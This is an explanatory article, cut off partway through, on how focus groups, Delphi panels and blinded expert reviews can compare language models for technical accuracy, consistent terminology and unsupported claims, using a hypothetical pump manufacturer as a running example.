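# Focus groups and expert reviews for comparing language models on technical accuracy and hallucination

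## Why practitioners are asked to compare language models

Focus groups and expert reviews compare language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, by showing what the models write to people who know the subject. Organisations use them to find out which model gets the facts right, uses the field's terms properly and avoids unsupported claims. In a focus group, a moderator leads a few participants in discussing the models' answers. In an expert review, each reviewer judges the answers separately, usually on fixed scales. When the reviewers are software developers judging code, documentation or explanations, the exercise is called a developer review.

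Suppose a company that makes industrial pumps is choosing among three language models to answer its engineers' questions about its manuals, service bulletins and test reports. All three write fluently and do well on published tests of science and programming, but none of those tests covers the company's pumps, and hardly anyone outside the company has seen the documents. An engineer who asks for the bolt torque for a pump housing needs the right figure, and a wrong figure in a well-written paragraph may do more harm than no answer. The people who can recognize a wrong figure work at the company, so it asks them to compare the models.

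### Outputs, and why they vary

A model's output is the text it returns for a prompt, which consists of a question or instruction and any accompanying documents. The model generates this text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one.

The software usually picks each token by a weighted random draw, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, so the same prompt can lead to different outputs. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero the software should always take the most likely token, but in practice outputs still vary. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes running the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different texts. All of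 them were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The cause was the load on the server, which processes many users' requests together in batches. The size of the batch affects the order in which the machine adds up rounded numbers. This can slightly change the sum, and with it which token is picked when two are almost equally likely. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found such differences negligible for tokens with a probability near 0 or 1 and considerable for those between 0.2 and 0.8. An engineer at the pump company who sees a wrong torque figure in one answer therefore cannot tell whether the model always gets it wrong or does so one time in ten.

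### Benchmarks, overlap metrics and LLM judges

A benchmark is a set of tasks and a scoring method that together stand for an ability nobody can measure directly. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, give the example of GSM8K, where the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the tasks are grade-school word problems, and the score is the share of answers that exactly match the correct one. Of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed from leading conferences, 81.3% used exact matching for at least part of the score, 13.0% used human ratings, and fewer than one in ten used complete real-world tasks. Exact matching works for a number or a multiple-choice letter, but it is little use for scoring three paragraphs on how to restart a pump after a seal failure.

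For longer texts, overlap metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words or word sequences an output shares with a reference text, usually one written by a person. They are cheap to run and give the same result every time, but they measure only wording. If the reference is "Close the valve before you vent the tank", the output "Vent the tank before you close the valve" contains the same eight words but reverses the procedure, while "Shut the valve first, then release the tank pressure" is correct but shares only half of them. Metrics that count longer sequences would partly catch the reversal, but they would also penalize the correct output more heavily.

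An LLM judge is a language model prompted to score outputs or choose between them, usually against written criteria. It can recognize paraphrases and judge thousands of answers overnight. But it may have systematic biases, and it may be no more reliable on pumps than the models it scores.

### Why teams turn to people

van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Results-Actionability Gap*, interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, between February and May 2025. Fifteen worked with domain experts to evaluate their products, and three used LLM judges. Several consulted public leaderboards to narrow the choice of model, but none ran a full public benchmark suite on the product itself; one called such benchmarks "bordering on useless" for the purpose. An engineer on a system that writes up clinical conversations explained the stakes: "one word wrong can negate the rest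 of the entire clinical report".

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, supports this. It covers agents, systems in which a language model uses tools to carry out tasks of several steps. Fifteen of the 20 teams interviewed had no benchmark set. Some worked in regulated fields with no public data, where building a test set took months of collecting and labelling. Others served clients whose setups differed too much for a common test. Teams chose models by trying the strongest available ones on their own task. Among the 31 survey respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% relied on people to check outputs and 52% used an LLM judge, often alongside the people. Both samples lean towards the researchers' own networks and date from 2025, so the percentages are rough. The reasons behind them have little to do with how good the models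 were that year, since a company using a stronger model would still have to build a test set for its private manuals.

Much of this human checking is informal. Twelve of the 19 practitioners started with what they called vibe checks, trying a few prompts and forming an impression. People do the same in public. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) draws on 40 model comparisons from YouTube, Reddit, blogs and news sites, each with at least one concrete test and a subjective verdict. Impressions are a reasonable start, but they are hard to check or to repeat when the next model comes out. To get past impressions, one practitioner whom van der Maden and colleagues interviewed prompted a model by hand until he knew what to look for, then generated a larger batch of responses with several models, prompts and temperature settings, and put them in a spreadsheet for users to rate.

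### The parts of a comparison

That spreadsheet already has most of the parts that any comparison needs. For the pump company they might look like this:

| Part | In the pump company's case | What someone has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 40 questions that engineers really asked | Which questions represent the work, and how many rare or dangerous ones to include |
| Models | Three models with the same documents and instructions | Which versions and settings make a fair trial |
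| Outputs | Three answers per model to each question, 360 in all | How many repeats to pay for, and whether to hide the models' names |
| Reviewers | Six engineers | Who knows the subject well enough |
| Criteria | Accuracy, terminology, speculation | What each score means |
| Rule for combining judgements | A ranking of the three models | Whether one dangerous error outweighs many good answers |

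Every row involves human judgement. Automated scoring moves some of it earlier, because someone still has to choose the questions and write the reference answers or the judge's instructions.

The criteria cover three qualities. Technical accuracy is whether an output's claims are correct by the standards of the field. Terminological consistency is whether the output uses the same term for a concept throughout, so that a "relief valve" in the first line is not called a "safety valve" in the fourth. Speculative content is any statement that goes beyond what the source material or established knowledge supports, even if it turns out to be true.

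The last row of the table is easy to neglect, but it can determine the result by itself. Suppose model A averages 4.6 out of 5 for accuracy but twice gives a torque figure that would crack a housing, while model B averages 4.3 with no such error. Model A wins if the models are ranked by average, but model B wins if any model with a dangerous error is excluded. Teams often leave this rule undecided. One practitioner in the interviews asked colleagues whether they would withdraw a product over bad scores, and nobody answered. Seventeen of the 19 practitioners had trouble acting on results, mainly because they could not tell from a low score whether the prompt, the model or the document search was at fault. This is somewhat easier for a company choosing between finished models, as long as all three receive the same documents. If each model comes with its own search system, the engineers are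 comparing the search systems as well as the models.

Focus groups give the company reasons and categories, while expert reviews give it separate judgements that it can count. In a focus group, the engineers might agree that they distrust any answer that omits the manual's revision number, which nobody had thought to put on the list. In a review, five of six engineers might mark an answer wrong. A show of hands at the end of a focus group is a poor substitute for that count because the participants have just heard one another's opinions.

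### The case for domain-specific hallucination benchmarks

If the company is going to pay experts anyway, it could use their time to build a lasting test. In *Language models should be subject to repeatable, open, domain-contextualized hallucination benchmarking*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2025) argue for doing this across the whole field. They define hallucination as any unqualified statement that a competent human expert judges incoherent, factually incorrect or unverified. A statement counts as unverified if it cites no source or an inadequate one.

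They make three demands of a benchmark and think none is enough alone. They want developers to be able to run it privately and repeatedly while they build, since otherwise developers will tune their models against the public scoreboard. In 2015, one team submitted 200 models to an image-recognition contest, more than all the other entrants combined. They also want the questions, code and scores to be open, and they want experts in the field to help write the benchmark, because outsiders do not know which distinctions matter.

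To show what goes wrong otherwise, the researchers collected 64 questions on voting rules and medical complaints, with answers from a political consultant, a physician and GPT-3.5 Turbo. The model was already old at the time, so the results bear only on the scoring method. An automated system gave each answer twelve scores. On the medical questions, the scores made the physician look much more likely to hallucinate than the model. His answers scored 14.93 for density of factual claims, against 4.97 for the model's, and zero for references to supporting evidence, against 1.78. Doctors do not cite sources to patients, and this one answered "med school" when the researchers pressed him to name one.

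The case is good evidence that a score can favor answers that look well supported over answers that show knowledge. It is weaker support for the conclusion Norman and colleagues draw, that experts must take part from the start. The consultant helped write the voting questions, while the researchers wrote the medical questions themselves and brought the physician in to answer them. But the two fields also differ in whether a question has one correct answer, and each had only one expert, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of involving experts early. Their definition of hallucination has a related problem, because it would count some of the physician's unsourced sentences as hallucinations if a model had written them word for word without a citation.

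Norman and colleagues address the obvious objection, which is cost. They accept that medical, legal or scientific experts can charge several hundred dollars an hour and that questions written for one field are rarely useful in a neighbouring one. But they argue that this expense is tiny compared with the cost of training a model, and that every research group can use good questions to test many generations of models. They doubt that the market will supply such questions, because firms will hold back test data that competitors could use. Only part of this argument applies to the pump company. It trains no models and cannot publish its manuals, so it has nobody to share the cost with. It can still reuse its 40 questions and the reviewed answers the next time it chooses a model. Pan and colleagues found teams in several industries doing roughly that, starting with a small set of trusted question-and-answer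 pairs and adding more from real use, with experts checking the additions.

### Bringing experts into the work

*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) examines how domain experts take part in designing and evaluating a language model from day to day. For this ethnographic study, the first author sat in with a three-person team at a private American university from June to August 2025. The team was building a chatbot to advise instructors on their teaching, and the experts were consultants who give such advice for a living.

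The developers first wanted recordings of real consultations as examples of good answers, but dropped the idea because recording might have damaged the trust that the consultations depend on. Staged conversations with four participants produced too little material, and the transcripts were messy. Finally, the developers built a simulated instructor, and 18 paid experts typed advice to it, producing more than 130 dialogues.

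The developers then drafted scoring criteria from online guides, found them generic, and held three 90-minute workshops, much like small focus groups, with two experts in each. The experts revised the draft, compared an LLM judge's scores with their own opinions, and tried the chatbot. They made the criteria more descriptive and found places where they disagreed with the judge, but most of their edits were small because they could not see how changing a criterion affected the scores. Several lost track of the task. One recalled having to remember "that the LLM was evaluating the chatbot, and we were evaluating the criteria". Another wanted to see the criteria beforehand, to have time to relate them to their own work.

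The team then tried something like an expert review, in which experts had to read each conversation in full, decide which criteria applied, give a rating and justify it. The team soon found this too tedious to continue, so the developers took over the rating, confident after the workshops that they knew how the experts would score. They also used the LLM judge to compare their chatbot with a standard GPT model, though the judge's scores could shift when they added something to its prompt. If both models scored almost perfectly on a criterion, the developers considered dropping it and trying another that might separate them. This makes sense when the aim is to find differences, but a team that picks its criteria after seeing the scores can end up with ones that favour its own model.

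One expert could also manage only two or three simulated conversations at a sitting before the problems began to repeat, and joked uneasily about handing over "all my tips and tricks" to a system that might take the job. Experts went along partly because they trusted their own university, and said they would have been less comfortable helping a commercial product. The study covered one team at one institution, and the researcher took part in its meetings, so it can show that these difficulties arise but not how often. The pump company could expect some of them. Its engineers would be judging answers of a paragraph or two, which is lighter work than reading whole consultations. But with 360 answers and six engineers, each would read 60 if every answer gets a single reader, or all 360 if the company wants to know whether its engineers agree.

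## Focus groups: what a discussion can show about model outputs

To find out why its engineers distrust an answer, the pump company can ask several of them together in a focus group. *Using Focus Groups in Studies of ISD Team Behaviour* (O'hEocha, Conboy and Wang, 2010) traces the method to Paul Lazarsfeld, Robert Merton and colleagues at Columbia University in the early 1940s. Marketing and health researchers use it widely, and software researchers started using it much later.

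Kontio, Lehtola and Bragge wrote an early guide for software engineers, *Using the focus group method in software engineering* (2004). They describe a group of three to twelve people, with a moderator who uses prepared questions to keep the discussion on topic. In three studies of their own, they found the method a quick and cheap way to collect practitioners' experience, partly because one person's remark reminds others of something similar. They also found that group dynamics can shape what people say, that participants may withhold company secrets or push their own agendas, and that complicated points are hard to take in by ear. Engineers have to read model outputs closely, so a session that compares models needs reading time and written judgements as well as discussion.

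### Running a session

*STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind study of how people want chatbots to behave, comes closest to a ready-made design. Eight online groups met between December 2022 and March 2023, with a total of 44 participants from four communities in the United States. Before the meeting, each participant rated six to nine chatbot conversations for appropriateness on a seven-point scale and gave reasons. The group then discussed the conversations for 90 minutes, and participants rated each conversation again after discussing it, without seeing one another's scores. The study was about harmful and biased language, so its results don't bear on technical accuracy, but the pump company could copy the sequence of rating, discussing and rating again.

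The company would first choose engineers who know different parts of the subject, such as seals, motors and field repairs. It should invite more than it needs. De França, Ribeiro and colleagues, in *Using Focus Group in Software Engineering*, selected ten developers at a software company for a session on coding guidelines, but only six could come. Managers who pick the participants can leave out critics. Project managers picked them when O’hEocha and colleagues studied three software teams at a financial firm. A head of department should not join a group that includes people who report to that department.

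If six to nine short conversations fill 90 minutes, six questions with one answer from each of three models, or 18 answers, already make a full session. Someone replaces the models' names with letters and reshuffles the letters for every question, so that participants don't start to favour one letter. Before seeing any answers, the organisers should also write down how they will pick the questions. They might draw three at random from the company's 40 and add three where a mistake could injure someone.

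Each engineer then reads the answers alone, with the manual available, scores them and writes a sentence or two of explanation. These are the only judgements that the other participants can't have influenced, provided that the engineers don't discuss the answers until everyone has finished. De França and colleagues had meant to keep their guidelines from the developers until the session, but some had already seen them. The researchers thought those developers were more likely to agree with each other, as if they had discussed the guidelines beforehand.

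The moderator opens with the answer on which the private scores differ most, and asks participants to explain their scores before asking anyone to name a winner. If one engineer gave an answer 5 and another gave it 2, a fact often explains the gap. For example, only one of them may have noticed that the answer relies on a superseded bulletin. When everyone is too polite to criticize, the moderator can assign sides so that nobody has to volunteer criticism. For a second session, with eight graduate students, de França and colleagues planned to have half the group argue for each guideline as "lovers" and the other half argue against it as "haters". Everyone would then drop the roles and suggest improvements.

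After discussing each question, the engineers score its answers again in private. The second score may well be better. *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) found that experts judging models' answers to scholarly questions often reflected on their own assessments and were open to revising them. An engineer whose score changes should write down a reason the company can check, such as "the bulletin gives a lower figure", rather than "the others convinced me".

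Someone besides the moderator should take notes. De França and colleagues say they may have missed some of what was said because they were concentrating on keeping the developers talking. O'hEocha and colleagues had three to six researchers in each session and placed several audio recorders around the room.

Finally, analysts code the transcript, which means labelling the relevant remarks and grouping the labels. If an engineer says "It never tells you which revision that torque came from", an analyst might label the remark "missing revision number" and later group it under "source cannot be traced". Two people should do this separately and then compare their results. In *STELA*, two authors independently turned participants' complaints into provisional rules for chatbots. They kept any rule that only one of them had found, and merged rules that had come up in several groups. A complaint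 that an answer "came off as judgmental and mean" became a rule against rude or judgemental replies. Bergman and colleagues then had outside experts check the resulting 38 rules against the participants' words.

### Six groups on health information

Researchers who show model outputs to focus groups mostly want to learn what can go wrong with those outputs. In *Large Language Models as Information Sources*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) held six online groups on vaccines, opioid use disorder and partner violence. Ten participants were public health professionals, including nurses, social workers and researchers. The other ten were members of the public who had looked for information on one of these subjects, and those in the opioid and violence sessions had lived through the problem. The researchers put professionals and the public in separate groups so that participants could speak among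 people with similar experience.

Each session began with how participants find and share health information and how they judge its quality. The researchers then explained that language models generate text by probability and can be inaccurate, and put questions adapted from real social media posts to ChatGPT and to Google AI Overview, the summary that Google shows above its search results. Participants could suggest questions of their own. They thought aloud about the quality of the answers, and ended by brainstorming what might go wrong if people relied on them. Three researchers coded some of the sessions independently and agreed on categories, and the first author coded the rest. They arrived at nine types of low-quality information:

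| Type | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Misinformation | False or partly false statements, whatever the intent |
| Dangerous advice | Guidance that could lead to harm |
| Oversimplified answers | One answer for everybody, when the right one depends on a person's history |
| Omission of critical details | Leaving out something essential, such as a safety plan for someone facing violence |
| Exaggeration | Overstating a risk or a benefit, such as that of prescribed opioids |
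| Biased statements | Favouring one group, perspective or outcome |
| Outdated or non-representative conclusions | Relying on old data, or on data that leaves some people out |
| Contradictory or confusing statements | Unclear or conflicting information, including conflicts between one answer and the next |
| Incorrect prioritization | An order or emphasis that does not match what matters most |

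A fact-checker checking an answer sentence by sentence would catch the misinformation but could easily miss some of the other problems. One professional explained that advice to set clear boundaries, which sounds reasonable, can provoke an abusive partner to further violence. Participants also noticed that models often answer in lists, and that readers may take the order as a ranking even if nobody intended one. The same problem can arise in pump engineering, where a technician will probably follow a numbered list from top to bottom.

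We can't tell from the study which of the two systems was better or how common each type of error was. Zhou and colleagues told participants clearly that they were not there to compare the systems. The researchers invited people solely because they were available, chose the demonstration questions with health risks in mind, and based the typology partly on their own interpretation. These limitations matter little for a list of errors to look for. The list may be missing a type, but the nine it includes are real possibilities that a company can check its own outputs for.

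### Five software testers

In *How Software Testers Perceive Large Language Models*, Silva, Perkusich and colleagues report a single 90-minute online focus group held in May 2025. The five participants were all testers at one research and development centre in Brazil, with a median of seven years' experience. Three had never used a language model for testing. The participants tried a tool that uses a language model to help write tests, discussed their work and their hopes and worries about such models, answered anonymous polls, and voted on 42 statements on an online whiteboard. Two researchers coded the transcript separately and sent participants a one-page summary to confirm.

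The testers had the most trouble with the early stages of testing, where requirements are often vague and plans out of date, rather than with the models. These stages received 21 of 30 negative votes. The testers rated saving time on routine tests as the biggest benefit, followed by catching unusual cases and helping junior staff learn. Their main worry about the models was sensitivity to the wording of a prompt: "One misplaced adjective and the model invents half the flow." Another tester said a model worked for online checkout but failed on the jargon of industrial control systems. These two remarks describe speculative content and weak terminology in the testers' own words, which is the kind of feedback the pump company would want from its engineers.

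The numbers are less reliable than the remarks. Each participant had three stickers for benefits, so five people could cast 15 votes, but the paper reports 30. Several of its tables are labelled as though ten people took part, and one quotation comes from a participant numbered nine. Data privacy received six negative votes, yet Silva and colleagues found a notable absence of privacy terms in the transcript. A statement on a whiteboard can attract votes even if hardly anyone would have raised it themselves, so a company should keep spontaneous remarks separate from answers to its prompts.

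### The missing comparison

No published focus group seems to have directly compared several language models on technical accuracy, though some have covered related subjects. *Clinician and patient perspectives on digital technology platforms for healthcare delivery* reports focus groups that discussed AI chatbots, but the moderators asked about experiences and concerns, not which model gave better answers.

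Comparisons that people loosely call focus groups are often surveys or panel ratings. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, three spine surgeons separately scored answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to 30 common questions, without knowing which model had written which. *Evaluating large language models as an educational tool for meningioma patients* compares four models by their average scores and the percentage of clinicians who preferred each, although its subtitle mentions "patient and clinician perspectives". In *Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans* (2026), 21 experts rated plans written by people, a GPT model and a Llama model. These can all be good ways to compare models, but a manager who reads that "a focus group of experts preferred model A" needs to know whether the experts talked to each other,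 because that affects how to interpret their agreement.

### When the whole group prefers model A

Suppose all six engineers in the pump company's session agree by the end that model A is more accurate than model B. Whether the company should believe them depends on how they came to agree, what they know about pumps, and which answers they read.

Agreement is most informative when people reach it independently. Suppose each of six engineers has a 70% chance of picking the more accurate model, and the two models are equally likely beforehand to be the more accurate one. If all six choose independently and pick A, the chance that A is more accurate is over 99%. If five of them follow whoever speaks first, the group will always be unanimous, but the chance that its pick is more accurate is only 70%, even though a report of the meeting would read the same.

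People follow a group, sometimes against what they can see. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, participants judged the length of lines after hearing several confederates give the same wrong answer. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with five confederates and one real participant in each group, and found an error rate of 33%. Offering money lowered the rate to 25%. With political statements instead of lines, the conformity rate was 38%. *A Systematic Review of Research on Conformity* describes a 2019 replication with political science students in Bosnia and Herzegovina, in which 59% conformed at least once. Conformity was stronger when the majority belonged to the participant's own group, as it would in a focus group of engineers who share an employer.

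These percentages can't be applied directly to a focus group. Asch's confederates all gave the same plainly wrong answer, while real colleagues tend to disagree among themselves and can check the manual. But the right line was obvious in Asch's experiment, and the right diagnosis of a seal failure often isn't, so an unsure engineer has more reason to defer. Opinions can also depend on one another without any group pressure. If the same person trained all six engineers, they may share the same mistake before the discussion starts.

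Participants also don't get an equal say. O'hEocha and colleagues cite warnings from earlier work on focus groups that dominant participants bring others into line, minority opinions go unspoken, and some groups split into factions. If the chief engineer talks for half the session, the transcript will mostly contain the chief engineer's reasons, and an analyst may mistake the others' silence for agreement.

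The organisers can also influence the discussion, because what people hear first can sway their later judgements, an effect called anchoring. *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (2025) describes workshops in which researchers asked software practitioners which qualities, such as security or ease of maintenance, matter most in code written by models. The researchers opened each session by presenting the findings of their literature review as a common frame of reference. Zhou and colleagues told their groups that models can be inaccurate before showing them any answers. Both were reasonable ways to inform people who might know little about the subject, but they make it harder to tell which concerns the participants would have raised unprompted. The pump company's moderator can avoid this by not mentioning the errors the company expects until the engineers have raised their own concerns.

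If only one of the six engineers understands motor currents and the other five defer on that question, the six votes reflect one person's knowledge. Discussion can improve on a vote by letting an engineer share knowledge the others lack. An engineer who knows that a bulletin replaced the torque figure last year can show it to the other five, and their second scores will be better than their first. Conformity would move the scores in the same way, so the company has to check the written reasons and the bulletin to tell whether the engineers learned something or only conformed.

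Even a knowledgeable group whose members think independently can only judge the answers it is shown. Bergman and colleagues generated hundreds of conversations per theme by prompting a language model to produce inappropriate replies, then picked the ambiguous ones and edited some of them for length and tone. These samples led to good discussions, but they were not meant to represent how the model usually behaves. The pump company could mislead itself unintentionally through its choice of questions. Suppose models A and B both answer 34 of its 40 questions correctly, and on the remaining six A is right four times and B twice. If a moderator who wants a lively session picks those six, the engineers will see A answer correctly twice as often as B, even though the scores over all 40 questions are 95% and 90%.

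Variation between repeated answers is less of a concern in some fields. *Performance of ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Pro, and DeepSeek-V3 in Patient-Facing Information* found that three models' answers about chest wall deformities stayed fairly stable when the researchers asked again. In such cases, one answer per question may be enough for a discussion, but repetition does not correct a biased choice of questions.

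### Nominal groups and Delphi rounds

Researchers who need a group's judgement often restrict how its members can influence each other. In the nominal group technique, participants meet but take turns. *How to use the nominal group and Delphi techniques* (McMillan, King and Tully, 2016) lists four stages: silent writing, a round in which each person presents ideas, clarification, and a vote or ranking. At the pump company, each engineer would silently list the errors in an answer, read one out when called on, ask about the others' items, and rank the errors on paper by seriousness.

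A vote by show of hands would undo much of this. In *Development of a core outcome set for clinical trials*, participants in an online nominal group used identification codes, which kept their first written thoughts and their votes anonymous. O'hEocha and colleagues did something similar in their focus groups by hanging a poster for each topic on the wall and asking people to stick written notes to it. Several participants could contribute at once, more or less anonymously, and quiet participants did not have to interrupt anyone.

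According to *Identifying competencies required for medication prescribing for general practice residents*, the technique needs only one meeting of 45 to 120 minutes with six to twelve people, so the company's six engineers would be just enough. The discussion is less spontaneous, though, because participants have to wait their turn, even when a remark would have prompted several others.

The Delphi technique replaces the meeting with questionnaires. Experts answer separately, an organiser sends them an anonymous summary of the group's answers, and they answer again. *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting such studies, lists anonymity, repetition and controlled feedback as the central principles and says that dropping any of them can introduce bias. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* says the anonymous questionnaires keep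 the experts' decisions independent. After the first round, those decisions are only partly independent because everyone has seen the summary, but the experts still don't know whose opinions they might feel awkward contradicting.

Delphi rounds can take months. For *Consensus on Care Competencies for Community Citizens in Japan*, ten experts took from November 2022 to June 2023 to complete two rounds of rating, in a variant of the method that also included meetings. *CASCADE*, a proposal for quicker group decisions in clinical research, lists the need for extensive resources among the drawbacks of such panels. When a company is choosing a language model, the developer may well replace the model before a process that long is over.

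*A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods* considers nominal groups less prone to groupthink than focus groups but more prone to it than Delphi panels. It also cites several studies in which nominal groups were less accurate and reliable than Delphi panels. The review covers forecasting, so it is only indirect evidence on judging a model's answers. Changing the group format also doesn't help if all the experts rely on the same outdated manual.

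If the company mainly wants its engineers' reasons, it could also interview them one at a time. In *Information leaflets vs artificial intelligence*, stroke survivors and professionals each rated pairs of answers, one from an AI system and one from a charity or similar website, in random order and without knowing the source. They then guessed which was which and explained their preference. Each interview took about an hour. Interviewing people separately kept them from being swayed by a group, but it also meant they couldn't correct each other's mistakes. For the pump company, group sessions in which engineers score the answers privately before and after the discussion are probably the best use of time, because they take six engineers about two hours and leave a record of what each one thought before the discussion.

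### From complaints to criteria

Such a session is most useful for improving the list of things to check. Participants in *STELA* objected when a chatbot made claims without linking to a source. In one conversation, the chatbot told a would-be doctoral student from rural Southeast Asia that five years in industry ruled out a scholarship, and a participant said it should have admitted that it couldn't tell. Most of the experts in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* also preferred a model that acknowledges its limits to one that attempts an unreliable answer. The pump company could turn complaints like these into two criteria: every figure must come with the manual's revision number, and the answer must say when the manual does not cover the question.

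A focus group can also reveal why people distrust an answer. For example, an engineer might rate a correct answer 2 out of 5 because it calls a relief valve a safety valve, and a technician who orders parts by name could order the wrong valve. With only the score, the company might assume the engineer was disputing the facts.

The discussion can't show how often a model makes these errors. If four of the six engineers complain about missing revision numbers, that doesn't mean two thirds of the answers lack them. All four may be talking about the same answer, or one engineer may have reminded the other three. Holding more groups until no new complaints appear, which researchers call saturation, would make the list of errors more complete but still wouldn't show how common each error is. To find the rate, the company has to have engineers mark each of the 360 answers, or a fair sample of them,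 separately against the criteria.

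## Expert and developer reviews: collecting separate judgements

When its engineers score answers separately, the pump company can count how often each model is wrong. But the count is unreliable if the engineers don't know the subject, if a model's name sways them, or if the strictest engineer happens to read most of one model's answers. Most decisions in designing a review are meant to prevent these errors.

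### Reviewers and questions

Job titles are weak evidence of expertise, since an engineer who has designed pumps for twenty years may never have opened a service bulletin. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study of professional work in 44 occupations, required its experts to have at least four years' experience and to complete a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) suggests a more direct check, an "exam set" of items with known answers. *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (Mokhova, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) gave software developers such a test. Candidates saw eight pairs of programs and answered a question about each, such as which had more comments. Only those who got all eight right could take part. The pump company could plant errors in five of ten answers and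 see which engineers find them.

Even qualified reviewers may disagree about what a score of 3 means on a scale from 1 to 5. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), each participant first practised on five questions with answers that already had scores, covering the whole scale. The results exclude these practice questions.

Experts are also the best source of questions, because they know what people in the job ask. The professionals in *GDPval* built tasks from their own work, and other experts reviewed every task at least three times. One expert in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* wrote deliberately misleading questions to see whether the system would accept a false assumption. Trick questions help find weaknesses, but a set made up of them won't show how a model handles ordinary questions. Experts in that study also adjusted their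 expectations as they learned what the system could do. If reviewers write questions while reading answers, the later questions may be easier or harder than the earlier ones. The pump company should collect all 40 questions before any model answers them and send the same set to every model. A second engineer should check the expected answers, because someone who remembers last year's torque figure will mark this year's as wrong.

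### Hiding the models' names

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a model's reputation affects ratings. Each of the 162 participants used one of six GPT or Claude models to recreate an image, write a job application message and invent funny acronyms. They first read a page about the model, which for two thirds of them described a stronger or weaker model than the one they got. Those who expected a stronger model rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 before using it, against 4.79 for those who expected a weaker one. The gap narrowed with use but didn't close. The quality of what people produced depended on the real model, not on the description.

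The participants were crowd workers doing creative tasks, so the effect may be smaller for engineers who check a figure against a manual. An engineer judging whether an explanation is clear is easier to sway. Labels can also affect a direct choice between texts. In *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024), people chose AI-rephrased texts 51% of the time without labels and 68% of the time when they were falsely labelled human-written.

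Hiding the model's name may not be enough. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), the evaluators also didn't know the study's hypothesis or that the transcripts came in pairs, and the researchers standardised the formatting. They couldn't hide the length of each conversation, so they checked separately whether it was related to the ratings.

Style can also reveal which model wrote an answer. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files, but OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. The researchers did not edit the answers themselves, because that would have changed what they were testing. The pump company could delete a model's mentions of its own name and leave the rest unchanged. At the end, it could ask the engineers to guess which model wrote which answers.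 If their guesses are no better than chance, the blinding probably worked.

### Who reads what, and in which order

Reading order can affect ratings because an average answer looks better after a terrible one and reviewers get tired. *Response drift across frontier large language models* used a Latin square, in which each model appears equally often in each position. With three models, one engineer would read the answers in the order A, B, C; another in the order B, C, A; and a third in the order C, A, B. Participants in that study each spent about 60 hours rating, and the researchers asked them to do no more than 60 ratings per session.

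Some reviewers are stricter than others, which matters when they read different answers. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 140,000 ratings of machine translations by professional translators. They simulated many smaller studies from these ratings to find which study designs would rank the systems the same way if repeated. They strongly recommend giving every system's translation of a text to the same rater, and recommend dividing the work equally among raters. If a strict engineer reads all three models' answers to a question, the strictness affects all three models.

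Another remedy is to adjust the scores afterwards by subtracting each reviewer's average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores vary. Riley and colleagues recommend this only weakly, because it helps most when the allocation was poor. It can also mislead, since an engineer who got the hardest questions will look strict.

### Scores, pairs and scales

Reviewers can score answers one at a time or compare them side by side. *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025) tested three ways for professional translators to assess the same translations: marking errors in one translation at a time, marking errors in two side by side, and picking the better of two. For English to German, agreement between translators, corrected for chance, was 0.23 with the first method, 0.36 with the second and 0.24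 with the third, where 1 is perfect agreement. Translators also marked errors more consistently when they saw both translations together. If the same error occurred in both, they marked the same words 79% of the time, compared with 45% when they saw the translations separately.

Song and colleagues estimate that picking the better of two translations costs about a third less than marking errors in single translations, but it doesn't show how good the winner is. If the manual gives a torque of 60 newton metres and models A and B answer 45 and 50, an engineer may prefer B, and the company won't learn that both are wrong. The number of pairs also grows quickly, from three with three models to 55 with eleven.

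An overall choice also combines accuracy with other qualities. In *GDPval*, experts ranked work without knowing who or what had produced it, and a comparison took over an hour on average. Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models, particularly on appearance, such as document formatting and slide layout. GPT-5 stood out for accuracy, including correct calculations. Both models date from 2025, but the pump company's overall favourite may likewise not be the one that gives the correct torque. The company could show engineers the models' answers to a question side by side, have them score each answer for accuracy, and only then ask for a favourite.

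A scale from 0 to 2 is quick to use, but an answer with the right torque figure and no revision number could get a 1, and so could one with the right procedure and the wrong torque figure. Longer scales separate such cases only if the rubric describes each score. Some researchers use an even number of points so that reviewers can't choose a neutral midpoint. Mokhova and colleagues gave developers six points, from strongly preferring one program to strongly preferring the other. This works for preferences, but for questions of fact the form should have a separate "cannot tell" box, so that an engineer who can't find the figure in the manual doesn't have to guess.

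### Repeat ratings and disagreements

With a fixed budget, more ratings per answer means fewer answers. Riley and colleagues recommend one rating per translation, so that the study covers as many texts as possible. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) uses simulations and seven datasets and finds nearly the opposite, that collecting more responses per item, even as many as 100, on fewer items can give more reproducible results.

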